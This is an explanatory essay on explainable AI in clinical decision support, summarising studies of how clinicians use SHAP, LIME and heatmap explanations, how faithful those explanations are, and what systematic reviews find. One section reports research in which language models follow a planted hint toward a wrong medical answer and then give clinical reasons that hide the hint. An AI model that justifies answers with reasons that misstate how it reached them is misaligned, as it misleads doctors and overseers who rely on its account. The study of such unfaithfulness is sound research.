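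When the output is a diagnosis, a method called conformal prediction can express uncertainty as a short list of possible diagnoses. The developer picks a target, such as 90%, and uses earlier patients to work out how long the list must be to contain the correct diagnosis that often. A doctor would interpret a list with only "benign" quite differently from one with "benign" and "malignant". A system can also give no answer when a case is too unlike its training data. Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024), in *Never tell me the odds*, class both approaches as "cautious" designs.

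More information isn't always better. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, asked 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, to classify breast images as healthy, benign or malignant. The clinicians judged ten images without AI, then ten with each of four increasingly detailed AI displays. The table gives estimates from the team's statistical model, and the two ratings are on a five-point scale.

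| Display | Correct diagnoses | Ease of understanding | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's diagnosis only | 74% | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Plus the probability of each diagnosis | 74% | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Plus the tumour's location | 66% | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Plus low- and high-confidence locations | 67% | 2.7 | 2.9 |

Accuracy fell by about seven points once the display included the tumour's location. The fullest display was significantly harder to understand than the simplest and took longer to use. Trust barely changed, so a trust questionnaire would not have detected the loss of accuracy. Clinicians still did better with any of the four displays than with no AI.

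Everyone saw the displays in the same order, from simplest to fullest, so tiredness or a harder set of images late in the session could explain part of the decline. Practice should have helped with the later displays, but evidently not enough to prevent the decline.

In *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Gambetti, Han and colleagues (2025) reviewed 31 evaluations and also found that explanations often increased clinicians' mental workload and didn't fit the way they reason. The tumour locations in the breast study were easy for the developers to add because they came from a network that outlines suspicious areas, but on the decision-centred view that is a poor reason to show them.

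### How clinicians use explanations

Even a good explanation doesn't help if the doctor doesn't read it. *Questions* (2025), a paper on prompting people to reflect when they use decision-support software, notes that users often don't take explanations into account. Those who do may read them selectively. Van Dort, Engelsma and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, reviewed 16 interview and focus-group studies and found that hospital staff mainly used explanations to validate the system's output and were more willing to accept a result that matched their own view of the case.

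If the doctor already suspects that the invented patient has diabetes, seeing glucose at the top of a list will feel like confirmation. The doctor may then never ask whether the patient had fasted.

Naiseh, Al-Thani and colleagues (2023), in *How the different explanation classes impact trust calibration*, studied how explanations affect whether clinicians trust a system as much as it deserves. They tested four kinds of explanation with 41 medical practitioners who often used decision-support software. According to Lu's catalogue entry on the study, *Clinical decision support*, participants confirmed or rejected prescriptions with the help of an AI recommendation, which was sometimes wrong and came with a local, global, example-based or counterfactual explanation.

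The practitioners' views of an explanation depended on its type and on whether the display suited the constraints of their job. Lu notes that an explanation of any type could bring a risk of over-reliance. This is a problem for the decision-centred view as well as for SHAP and heatmaps, because the study included the counterfactuals and examples that supporters of that view favour.

### Designs that slow the doctor down

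Some researchers respond by changing when and how the doctor receives advice. Cabitza and colleagues use the term "frictional AI" for systems that deliberately make the doctor do some of the thinking. They suspect that ready-made answers make doctors over-dependent and, in time, less skilled, though they admit that this still needs strong evidence.

For the invented patient, the software could ask the doctor for an estimate before showing the 52%. It could make the doctor wait a few seconds, or ask a question such as "Did she fast before the test?" It could also give the reasons for and against testing her and leave out the number.

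Friction takes time, which a busy doctor may not have. Asking for the doctor's estimate first protects against automation bias, but people tend to stick to an answer they have already given. In the ORACLE trial, anaesthesia clinicians anchored to their own predictions and gained nothing from a good model.

Cabitza and colleagues tested a design that gives doctors example-based explanations instead of advice. Sixteen orthopaedists, six of them still in specialist training, looked for fractures in 18 spine X-rays and recorded a first diagnosis for each. The system then showed three similar X-rays from past patients, two with the same diagnosis as the doctor's and one with the opposite diagnosis, to raise the possibility that the doctor was wrong. The doctor then gave a final diagnosis without seeing a verdict or a probability from the AI.

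The number of correct diagnoses out of 288 rose from 227 (78.8%) to 233 (80.9%). Ud Din and colleagues call this improvement significant, but Cabitza and colleagues report that it was not (p = 0.53). The doctors changed their minds only 16 times, 11 for the better and five for the worse. Cabitza's team estimates that confirming an effect this small would take about 6,000 diagnoses.

Similar cases can also mislead. For one X-ray with a fracture that was hard to see, the system's closest matches were spines without fractures. A doctor who relied on them would have been more likely to miss the fracture. Showing two cases that match the doctor's first answer and one that doesn't also gives that answer a majority, whether or not it is right.

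A handful of examples is also a poor way to convey the invented patient's risk. If her doctor saw three similar women and two had diabetes, that would suggest a risk of 67%. If all three or only one had it, that would suggest 100% or 33%.

### Showing the case for both diagnoses

A "judicial" design presents evidence for competing diagnoses and leaves the diagnosis to the doctor. Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025), in *From Oracular to Judicial*, tested this with 16 spine surgeons and radiologists and 18 difficult X-rays. The doctors recorded a diagnosis on their own, then saw a heatmap for each of two opposing diagnoses. Experienced doctors improved significantly on complex cases (p = 0.045). Less experienced doctors benefited less, possibly because weighing two heatmaps took too much effort.

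The result is encouraging, but with a p-value of 0.045 in a subgroup of 16 people, it could easily be due to chance. The doctors' second look at every X-ray may also have contributed. The experiment compared the two heatmaps with no assistance rather than with ordinary AI advice, so it can't show that the design reduces automation bias. Another drawback is that the heatmaps appear to give both diagnoses equal standing even when the model has 95% confidence in one, so the doctor can't tell that one is much stronger.

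A study that Fregosi and colleagues described while still collecting data makes the missing comparison. Medical students and clinicians diagnose five cases with a single recommendation and its explanation, then five more with two competing diagnoses, which come either from one system or from two systems that each support one of them. The team measures accuracy, confidence and whether participants feel that the decision is still theirs. The single recommendation always comes first, so the team acknowledges that improvement from practice could be mistaken for a benefit of the judicial design.

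### What clinicians ask for, and whether it helps them

In the studies that Van Dort and colleagues reviewed, hospital staff wanted short explanations they could quickly understand and act on. Staff found SHAP plots hard to read. Colour coding, simple charts, patient data for context and grouping similar inputs made displays easier to use. One participant in a study of children's intensive care objected to "the mental gymnastics you'd have to do" to interpret a prediction at three in the morning.

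Clinicians also want explanations to cover the factors they weigh in their own judgments. In *Advancing Human-Centered AI in Clinical Decision Support* (Wu, Vera and colleagues, 2026), 16 people who work in HIV care tried a prototype that displayed a patient's risk of treatment failure with a LIME explanation. They used familiar laboratory results to make sense of the prediction, but said that social circumstances were central to their own judgment of risk. They also wanted to know what to do about a high score. Their trust was conditional, and they said it would develop over time. The prototype showed only fixed, illustrative risk levels for three sample patients, so participants could not find out whether their trust would be justified.

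Clinicians ask for more than explanations. In interviews for *Explainable AI in healthcare*, medical and AI experts said that a system's technical competence, its reliability and how understandable it seems all influence doctors' trust.

An obvious objection is that asking people what they like doesn't show what helps them, and the evidence supports it. In the spine experiment, trainees rated the similar cases as more useful than specialists did, yet none of the trainees became more accurate, while 60% of the specialists did. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they had understood an AI's output. If doctors can't tell whether they have understood an explanation, their satisfaction with it is a poor guide to its value.

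Interviews are still useful for finding out why an explanation fails. A developer can learn from a dozen conversations that doctors can't read a SHAP plot, in which case it won't help them, however accurate it is. Testing whether the replacement improves decisions requires an experiment. The invented patient's clinic could give its doctors a set of records, some with a mistyped glucose result, and show every doctor the same predicted risks. Half of the doctors, chosen at random, would also see the counterfactual sentence about glucose. If the sentence helps, those doctors should catch more of the mistyped results than the others do, without ordering many needless repeat tests for patients whose results were correct.

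## Do explanations show what the model did?

Doctors who compare an explanation with a patient's record are checking the model only if the explanation accurately shows how the model reached its prediction. The case for explaining black-box models depends on that accuracy. A points-based score or a small additive model doesn't need a separate explanation, because doctors can see how it calculates a prediction.

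Researchers test indirectly whether an explanation is faithful to what the model did. They change the network or the input and check whether the explanation or the prediction changes as it should, or they compare the explanation with a doctor's judgment.

### Replacing the model's weights with random numbers

A neural network stores what it learns in its weights. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced those weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from output to input, and redrew the heatmap after each step. A heatmap that reflects what the network learned should change a lot. They also compared heatmaps from networks trained on the correct labels with heatmaps from networks trained on shuffled labels, which a network can only memorise.

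Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation failed. Guided backpropagation traces the score back to the pixels and discards negative signals. Its heatmaps hardly changed even when every weight was random, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects without any training. On a chest X-ray, a method like this could outline a tumour even if the network had learned nothing about tumours.

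The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes passing the test as necessary for any explanation method. Passing it shows that a heatmap depends on the model, but not that the heatmap is right.

Whether a method passes also depends on the details of the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, so it was known which object a heatmap should highlight. Guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object and passed. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) ran the random-weights test on chest X-rays. A method passed if scrambling the network's weights changed the heatmaps at least as much as switching to a different patient's X-ray did. Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation both passed.

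*SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) tested heatmap methods on 60 medical images. Two relatives of Grad-CAM produced almost the same heatmaps before and after randomisation, with correlations of 1.000 for Eigen-CAM and 0.920 for LayerCAM. LayerCAM was also the best of the established methods at locating the right region, so a heatmap can highlight the right area without reflecting what the network learned.

### Deleting what the explanation ranks highest

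Another test removes the inputs that an explanation ranks highest and measures how far the prediction moves. Hiding the invented patient's glucose lowers the average prediction from 52% to 20%, hiding her BMI lowers it to 36%, and hiding her age lowers it to 46%. SHAP passes because it ranked the three in that order, but an explanation that ranked age first would fail.

To test a heatmap, software deletes small patches of the image, starting with the brightest on the heatmap, and tracks how quickly the network loses confidence. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) tested seven heatmap methods this way on a network that classifies breast MRI scans as no lesion, benign or malignant. For comparison, they deleted patches in random order. The table gives the network's average confidence over the whole deletion, so a lower figure means a more faithful heatmap.

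| Order of deletion | Patches painted black | Patches left out of the network's calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.417 |

When deleted patches are blacked out, Grad-CAM looks barely better than chance, and HiResCAM, designed as a more faithful version of Grad-CAM, looks slightly worse. This is probably because a scan with black squares is unlike anything in the training data, so the network loses confidence whichever patches are missing. When the network skips the missing patches instead, both methods clearly beat random deletion.

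Poolpol and colleagues stress that the ranking of methods depends on choices such as how patches are removed, but Grad-CAM and one other method were the top two under all four ways of removing them, with only their order varying. The network classified just 57% of the test scans correctly, so the ranking may not hold for more accurate models.

Tables of patient data have the same problem. If the software hid the invented patient's glucose by setting it to zero, the model would make its prediction from a value that no living person could have.

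### Comparing heatmaps with radiologists' outlines

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) compared seven heatmap methods with radiologists at locating ten findings, such as fluid around the lung. Two radiologists outlined each finding to set the standard. Three others marked the same images to show how closely one group of experts matches another.

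Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven methods, but its overlap with the standard was on average 26.6% worse than that of the second group of radiologists, and its brightest point landed inside the outline 29.4% less often. The gap was largest for lung lesions, where the overlap was 76.2% worse. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM did 56.1% better than the radiologists. It did worst on findings that were small, irregular or in several places at once.

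The network detected tubes and other support devices with an AUROC of 0.969, yet the brightest point of the Grad-CAM heatmap fell on the device in only 36% of cases. Perhaps Grad-CAM highlighted the wrong place, or perhaps the network relied on something else in the image. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison can't distinguish between these explanations. Agreement with a radiologist measures whether a heatmap is plausible, but a heatmap that misses the disease may still accurately show what the network used.

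Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, tested Grad-CAM heatmaps from three networks on 1,345 mammogram images with cancer. The heatmap's brightest point fell on or within 5 mm of the tumour in 58% of images of non-dense breasts but only 44% of images of dense ones. About half of that gap came from differences between the cases, mainly because cancers in dense breasts were more often clusters of calcium specks, which heatmaps locate less well. The remaining gap of 7.6 points was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

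Jaheen then ran two deletion tests. In the first, removing the most highlighted pixels lowered the network's score more than removing the least highlighted ones in 94% to 99% of images, so the heatmaps reflected something the networks used. In the second, Jaheen filled in the tumour with the surrounding tissue. This lowered the score less in dense breasts, which means the networks relied less on the tumour there. The networks were also less accurate on dense breasts, with an AUROC of 0.76 compared with 0.82.

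Some of the apparent faults in the heatmaps were therefore faults in the networks. This gives some support to explaining black boxes, because a heatmap that misses the tumour may be a useful warning. To recognise the warning, however, a radiologist would need to know that the heatmap was faithful and already know where the tumour was. The images were also digitised film with tumours that radiologists had already found, so the results don't show what would happen in screening.

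### Why SHAP and LIME can disagree about one patient

Two methods can both describe a model correctly but explain the same prediction differently. One reason is that they compare the patient with different baselines. When the invented patient was compared with the clinic's average patient, glucose had the largest SHAP share. If the software compared her only with people who have the same glucose result, BMI would get 16 points, age 6 and glucose none. Her doctor would then have no prompt to recheck the glucose test, as the first explanation would have given.

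LIME varies the patient's own data. Suppose the predicted risk rises with glucose up to a certain level and then stays flat, and her glucose is well above that level. If LIME changes her glucose only slightly, the prediction won't change, so glucose will get almost no weight. SHAP will still give glucose a large share of the prediction, because hers is far above average. Both explanations are accurate, since her high glucose is a main reason for the prediction and a slightly lower result would not change it.

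The same issue affects heatmaps. Integrated gradients, a method in the study by Adebayo and colleagues, compares each pixel with a reference image, often a plain black one, and multiplies the difference by the pixel's influence on the score. With a black reference, a black pixel gets no credit because the difference is zero. A collapsed lung appears on an X-ray as an unusually dark area, so a black reference could hide the region that reveals the disease.

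Correlated inputs also cause SHAP and LIME to disagree. SHAP may split the credit between BMI and waist size, while LIME, which reports only a few inputs, might include BMI and omit waist size. Both methods also create artificial patients, some of whom combine a very high BMI with a slim waist. The training data contain almost nobody like that, so the model's predictions for these patients are little better than guesses. SHAP and LIME create and weight artificial patients differently, so these unreliable predictions affect their explanations in different ways.

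The last cause is random sampling. Three inputs can become known in only six orders, but 12 inputs have about 479 million, so general-purpose SHAP software usually tries a random sample of them. In the invented patient's table, the order BMI, glucose, age gives BMI and age 6 points each, while the order glucose, BMI, age gives BMI 16 and age 6. A small sample could therefore rate BMI equal to age or far above it. LIME's random variations have a similar effect.

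More computing reduces this error, and TreeSHAP avoids it for models built from decision trees, but computing can't determine which comparison group is right or how to divide the credit between BMI and waist size.

### How intensive-care staff reacted to conflicting explanations

Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses from Australian intensive care units about this problem. They used a prototype that warns staff up to eight hours before a patient's condition is likely to set off the hospital's early warning score. For each of two patients, the screen showed the three main factors behind the alert according to two explanation methods.

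All the alerts were correct. For the first patient, one method's top factor was the vital sign that later triggered the alarm, and the other method left that sign out. For the second patient, both methods listed the right vital sign but ranked it differently.

The disagreement didn't bother the participants much as long as the alerts were accurate. Twelve of the 14 saw an explanation as a prompt to review the patient, alongside everything else they knew. A senior nurse would take an alert seriously "even if the explanation's not that great", because working out the cause was the staff's job. Six participants valued accurate predictions over accurate explanations, as supporters of validation would. But one senior doctor said that a factor out of context could make them less certain.

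These answers are weaker evidence than they seem, because tolerating a poor explanation does no harm when the alert is right. The interviews did not include a false alarm with a convincing explanation, which is the case that could hurt a patient. Twelve participants also said they trusted a tool more when it matched their own thinking. Staff who judge explanations this way would prefer a plausible one to a faithful one when the two differ. The sample was small, the team recruited partly through its own contacts, and none of the participants had used an AI-driven tool of this kind at work.

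### How heatmaps exposed shortcuts in COVID-19 models

The best evidence for post-hoc explanation comes from using it to search for faults in a whole model. Early in the pandemic, several teams reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a network from similar data. The 408 X-rays of patients with COVID-19 came from an online collection, gathered largely from figures in scientific papers, while the 112,120 X-rays without it came from a single American hospital. The network could therefore use any difference between the two sources, medical or not, to tell them apart.

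The network did well on new images from the same sources but lost half its performance on X-rays from Spain. To find out why, the team made heatmaps, using many real X-rays as the reference instead of a single arbitrary image. Some bright areas were in the lungs, but others were on the letters that mark the patient's left or right side, on arrows added to the image, and at the edges of the picture. The team also trained a second system to make X-rays without COVID-19 look like those with it, and this system often altered the same markers.

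To test these suspicions, they swapped the side markers between two X-rays, one from a patient with COVID-19 and one from a patient without it. The network's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the patient without the disease and fell by a factor of about 280 for the patient with it. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the image, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 pictures, raised the odds about 700-fold.

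A network can do well at a new hospital for the wrong reason, which is a serious problem for those who rely on validation alone. Some irrelevant cues, such as the patient's position, differed between sick and healthy patients in both the training data and the new hospital's data, so a network could use them to pass the test. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that developers should have to use explainable AI before a model reaches patients.

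In their own study, the heatmaps played a more modest role. The first sign of trouble was an ordinary validation result, a drop in performance on the Spanish X-rays. The heatmaps suggested a possible cause, and the swaps confirmed it. Researchers can also find shortcuts without heatmaps. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used models that each look for one property, such as sharpness, and checked whether that property separated the X-rays with COVID-19 from the others. It found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in COVIDx, a widely available dataset, but none in three datasets that medical professionals had assembled. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* reports that the problem isn't limited to COVID-19 models and recommends checking the data before training.

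### Why a fault in a model is easier to find than an error in one prediction

Heatmaps that are good enough to find a shortcut may still be too unreliable for judging one patient's result. Suppose a network relies on the side marker in 100 of 1,000 X-rays and on the lungs in the other 900, and the heatmap highlights the correct one of the two 70% of the time. The heatmap would highlight the marker in 340 X-rays, but the network would have relied on the marker in only 70 of them.

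| | Heatmap highlights the marker | Heatmap highlights the lungs |
|---|---|---|
| Network relied on the marker (100) | 70 | 30 |
| Network relied on the lungs (900) | 270 | 630 |

A developer who sees 340 highlighted markers has a good reason to investigate. Swapping the markers on all 1,000 images would show which predictions depend on them. The developer loses only some time on the false leads.

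If the heatmap for a single X-ray highlights the marker, the chance that the network relied on the marker is 70 in 340, or about 21%. A doctor who rejected every such prediction would discard about four properly based predictions for each one that relied on the marker, and would still miss 30 cases in which the network relied on the marker but the heatmap highlighted the lungs. Doctors also usually can't swap markers and rerun the model during a clinic. Saporta's team reached a similar conclusion from its own data. In Ridley's article *Solving the 'black box'*, the team calls heatmaps "not yet reliable enough" to validate individual clinical decisions.

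### Whether a language model's reasons match its answer

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can give reasons for its answer in plain sentences. For the invented patient, it might write that her high glucose, BMI and age suggest diabetes. This is easier to read than a list of SHAP shares. But the model generates the reasons as text, just as it generates the answer, so they may not describe how it reached that answer.

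Researchers also test these reasons by deletion. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave 100 medical exam questions to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 models since replaced by newer versions. Each model gave up to five reasons, each with a quotation from the question. When the team blanked out one quotation at a time and asked again, the answer changed only about 10% of the time. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a similar test on six other models with 150 questions. Removing a cited clinical concept changed the answer 23.3% of the time.

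These figures probably understate how much the models used the reasons in their explanations. If a patient has three signs of diabetes, a good doctor would make the same diagnosis if any one of them were missing, even though all three contributed to the diagnosis.

Bolla and colleagues also found that 21% of the concepts cited for correct answers affected the answer, compared with 40% for wrong answers. They suggest that models reach many correct answers by shortcuts and justify them afterwards. But easy questions often contain several clues that support the same answer, which would produce the same pattern. Some models also changed their answers when the team repeated a question, and the test may have counted some of these random changes as evidence that a concept mattered. Random changes are more likely on hard questions, where wrong answers are common.

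Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, tested whether models' written reasoning reflects changes to the question. They used 14 models, most of them small and available for anyone to download. When the team changed "acute" to "chronic" in a question about which drug prevents acute mountain sickness, one model still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same answer. After 72.9% of edits that changed the severity, negated a finding, or altered the patient's age or sex, the model gave the same answer and its reasoning never mentioned the new detail.

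Keeping the original answer was usually reasonable, since two clinicians checked 197 edited questions and found it still defensible in 98.5% of them. The problem is the reasoning, which a doctor might read as evidence that the model had considered the new detail. The models also did about as well when the team corrupted their reasoning or told them to answer without reasoning. This may not hold for the most capable models, because the team could not see the full reasoning of the three commercial models in the study.

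Planting a hint avoids most of these difficulties because researchers then know what changed the answer. Afolabi and colleagues added a line to each question stating that a wrong option was correct.

| | ChatGPT-5 | Claude 4.1 Opus | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the option in the hint | 74% | 80% | 85% |
| Fall in accuracy, in percentage points | 65 | 69 | 74 |
| Mentioned the hint in its reasons | Almost never | 51% | Almost never |

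ChatGPT and Gemini usually gave medical reasons for answers they had taken from the hint. Claude mentioned the hint about half the time but still followed it in most cases. The team searched the explanations for set phrases, so it may have missed a few subtle acknowledgments.

A real medical record would rarely contain such a blunt instruction, but a referral letter might name the wrong diagnosis. If a model followed the letter and then justified the diagnosis by citing the patient's symptoms, her doctor might mistake this for an independent second opinion.

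## What systematic reviews find about trust and decisions

Doctors may ignore a faithful explanation or believe an unfaithful one, so tests of the model alone can't show whether explanations help in a clinic. Three systematic reviews have gathered the studies that tried explanations on clinicians, and their tallies disagree. Clinicians' trust rose in 5 of 10 studies in one review, 4 of 10 in another and 24 of 33 in the third. (The review by Alkhanbouli and colleagues counted which methods developers use, so it has no bearing on this question.)

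### How the reviewers chose their studies

Rosenbacke and colleagues included ten studies, all of which measured clinicians' trust, and did not restrict study size. They rated the risk of bias in every study as moderate or moderate to high.

Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, asked more broadly what determines whether clinicians decide better with AI. They searched three databases for papers published between June 2013 and May 2025 and found 5,850 after removing duplicates. They read 760 in full and kept 45, of which 19 studied explanations. They required at least 30 participants because they thought results from smaller groups were unlikely to hold for clinicians in general. This excluded 222 papers. The median study they kept had 86 participants.

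Jackson and colleagues conducted a scoping review, which maps what researchers have studied and often leaves out quality ratings. They report no risk-of-bias ratings, so their main safeguard is the size of the studies. Cochrane distinguishes bias from imprecision, and a larger sample reduces only imprecision, so a study of 200 doctors can still be biased by poor design.

Ud Din and colleagues looked only at medical imaging and set no minimum sample size. They searched five databases up to November 2025, screened 5,687 records and kept 51 studies. The studies had between 1 and 118 participants, with a median of 10. The reviewers rated 31 studies as having a high risk of bias, 13 as moderate and 8 as low. These ratings add up to 52 studies, not 51, so at least one of the figures is wrong.

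The risk-of-bias ratings also depend on sample size. A study with fewer than ten clinicians automatically counted as high risk, however well designed, and one with 10 to 19 could be rated moderate at best. Small studies deserve little weight, but the 31 high-risk ratings don't mean that 31 studies had flawed designs.

Small samples are common across the field. Gambetti and colleagues also describe the 31 evaluations in their survey as typically small. More than 80% of them tested post-hoc methods such as SHAP and Grad-CAM. Many papers on explanations include no test with users. In *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025) had 274 health care papers left after two rounds of screening for user evaluations. On closer reading, 84 of these contained no user study, 39 had not evaluated the explanation,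 and 18 had tested people without relevant knowledge. The final review included 82 studies.

Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues also excluded 19 papers in which no trained model made the predictions. Jackson and colleagues included such papers, and in 12 of their 45 studies, the researchers had written the AI's advice themselves. Writing the advice lets researchers decide exactly when it is wrong, but clinicians may respond differently to a real model's errors.

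### The tallies side by side

| | Rosenbacke and colleagues | Jackson and colleagues | Ud Din and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search ended | March 2023 | May 2025 | November 2025 |
| Studies included | 10 | 45, of which 19 on explanations | 51 |
| Participants per study | 2 to 295 | At least 30, median 86 | 1 to 118, median 10 |
| Trust | Rose in 5, no effect in 3, varied in 2 | Rose in 4, unchanged in 3, fell in 3 | Rose in 24, mixed in 7, unchanged in 1, fell in 1 |
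| Decisions | No tally | Better in 5, no effect in 6, worse in 2 | Better in 23, mixed in 6, no effect in 4, worse in 1 |
| Safety | No tally | No tally | Better in 2, mixed in 1, no effect in 1, worse in 2 |
| Risk of bias | Moderate or higher in all | No ratings | High in 31, moderate in 13, low in 8 |

The decisions row covers performance measures, mostly diagnostic accuracy. The safety row covers the few studies that tested whether explanations keep clinicians from accepting wrong advice.

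Explanations improved decisions in 38% of the relevant studies in the review that required a minimum study size, and in 68% of those in the review that did not. This difference would be expected if small studies tend to overstate the benefits, but it doesn't prove that they do, because the two reviews also cover different kinds of data and classify results differently.

In their imaging review, Ud Din and colleagues rated eight studies as having a low risk of bias. They describe clinicians' diagnoses in three of these, and explanations also did not improve the diagnoses in any of the three. One is the breast-imaging experiment, in which accuracy fell once the display included the tumour's location. In another, 45 emergency physicians received AI predictions with Grad-CAM heatmaps during their normal work and did not change their diagnoses. The third, with 35 neurosurgeons, is described below.

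The four safety results, two favourable and two unfavourable, are too few to support a conclusion. One favourable result comes from the spine X-ray experiment with similar past cases, where the gain was not statistically significant. The other comes from a test of a "judicial" display of opposing evidence. In one of the unfavourable results, ten clinicians accepted a worrying 86% of an AI's predictions in a test that included deliberately wrong ones. Ud Din and colleagues give no matching rate for clinicians who saw the predictions without explanations, so the explanations may not have caused this. The other unfavourable result comes from the breast-imaging experiment.

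### Which of the ten trust studies had a comparison

To find out whether explanations raise trust, researchers have to compare clinicians' trust in the same AI with and without explanations. Judging by Rosenbacke and colleagues' descriptions, only three of the ten studies they reviewed clearly made a comparison of this kind.

| Participants | What the study did | Compared with unexplained AI? | Trust |
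|---|---|---|---|
| 295 physicians in Taiwan | Survey on AI with and without explanations | Yes, by asking for opinions | Rose |
| 223 physicians reading X-rays | Advice with and without marks on the image | Yes | No effect |
| 41 physicians and pharmacists | Four kinds of explanation and none | Yes | Varied |
| Intensive-care clinicians, number not given | SHAP explanations put into words | Unclear | Rose |
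| 86 radiographers | Survey of views on AI | No | Rose |
| 31 pathology professionals | Ratings of heatmaps | No | Rose |
| 24 physicians and pharmacists | Interviews while using a prototype | No | Varied |
| 13 radiologists | Confidence in their own reading of knee images | No | No effect |
| 10 physicians | Ratings of a brain-tumour model | No | Rose |
| 2 physicians | Ratings of three systems | No | No effect |

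Each of the three clear comparisons had a different result. The Taiwanese survey found that physicians were more willing to trust AI if they saw its results as explainable. Explanations may have increased their trust, but doctors who like AI may also rate it highly on every question.

In the X-ray study, marks on the image had no meaningful effect on the doctors' confidence in their diagnoses. The 117 internal and emergency medicine doctors diagnosed more accurately with the marks (p = 0.042), but the 106 radiologists did not. A tally of trust results counts this study as "no effect" and omits the gain in accuracy. The study's advice was correct, according to its title, so the study can't show how the marks would affect doctors who receive wrong advice.

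Naiseh and colleagues studied four kinds of explanation with 41 practitioners. Participants found examples and counterfactuals easier to understand than the other two. They were more inclined to accept a recommendation that came with an explanation, but the explanations did not help them spot incorrect recommendations.

Four of the seven other studies reported a rise in trust. In the pathology study, for example, 70% of participants agreed that the explanations had increased their trust, and about 10% disagreed. These answers reflect how pathologists feel about heatmaps, but they are weak evidence that heatmaps increased trust, because people are poor judges of why their own attitudes have changed and nobody in the study rated the AI without heatmaps.

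### The neurosurgeon study

Both 2026 reviews include a study that separated the AI's answer from its explanation. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues recruited 35 neurosurgeons in Canada, 21 of them residents. The participants judged from brain scans whether each tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade of glioma, or a lower-grade glioma.

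For each of 25 scans, participants first recorded their own answer. They could change it after seeing the AI's answer, and again after seeing a heatmap. The AI was right about 22 of the scans. The researchers had compared 16 heatmap methods and chosen SmoothGrad, which reflected the network's calculation most accurately. This made the study a fair test of heatmaps, although even the best of the 16 methods may be inaccurate.

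| Condition | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Neurosurgeon alone | 82.5% |
| With the AI's answer | 87.7% |
| With the AI's answer and a heatmap | 88.5% |

The gain from the AI's answer was statistically significant (p = 0.002), but the further 0.8-point gain from the heatmap was not (p = 0.35). With full assistance, the neurosurgeons did about as well as the AI alone, at 88%.

The team also reports how individual decisions changed. Altogether, the neurosurgeons made 759 decisions in each condition, 670 on scans that the AI got right and 89 on scans that it got wrong. (Six participants stopped early, so the percentages for these totals differ slightly from the averages above.)

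| Correct decisions | Alone | With the AI's answer | With a heatmap too |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right (670) | 576 | 612 | 616 |
| When the AI was wrong (89) | 50 | 42 | 43 |
| All (759) | 626 | 654 | 659 |

The AI's answer led the neurosurgeons to correct 36 mistakes and abandon eight correct decisions. The heatmaps they saw next had almost no effect on the cases where the AI was wrong. In those cases, they corrected three decisions and changed two others from right to wrong. Across all the scans, they made nine changes for the better and four for the worse after seeing the heatmaps.

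Jin and colleagues think the heatmaps failed because they marked a region but didn't describe any clinical feature in it that would help a doctor recognise a wrong answer. A heatmap over the tumour looks much the same whether or not the AI has graded the tumour correctly.

The study can't rule out a small benefit from the heatmap. The team calculated its sample size from a pilot with six residents, aiming to detect the much larger effect of the AI's answers. On the other hand, the neurosurgeons saw the heatmap on their third look at the same scan, so the extra look could account for some of the five additional correct decisions.

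Participants were asked before each heatmap appeared whether they wanted to see it, and 23 of the 35 said yes for fewer than 30% of the scans. They were more likely to say yes when the AI disagreed with them, which is when an explanation could be most useful.

### One study, two verdicts

In the neurosurgeon study, the AI's answer accounted for 5.2 of the 6 percentage points in the rise from 82.5% to 88.5%. Ud Din and colleagues cite the whole rise when they list the study among the 23 in which explanations improved decisions, though they also report that the heatmaps added no significant improvement. Jackson and colleagues classify the study as showing no effect on performance, which fits the data better.

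The review probably contains other errors of this kind. To judge whether explanations improved decisions, Ud Din and colleagues accepted comparisons with either clinicians using AI without explanations or clinicians using no AI. In the second comparison, any benefit from the AI itself is counted as a benefit of the explanations. By this standard, the Prescience experiment would count as a success for explanations, even though no anaesthetist saw the risk score alone. The 23 also include the spine X-ray experiment, despite its non-significant result. Without these two studies, the tally would be 21 of 34, and the published counts don't show how many of the others compared clinicians with and without AI.

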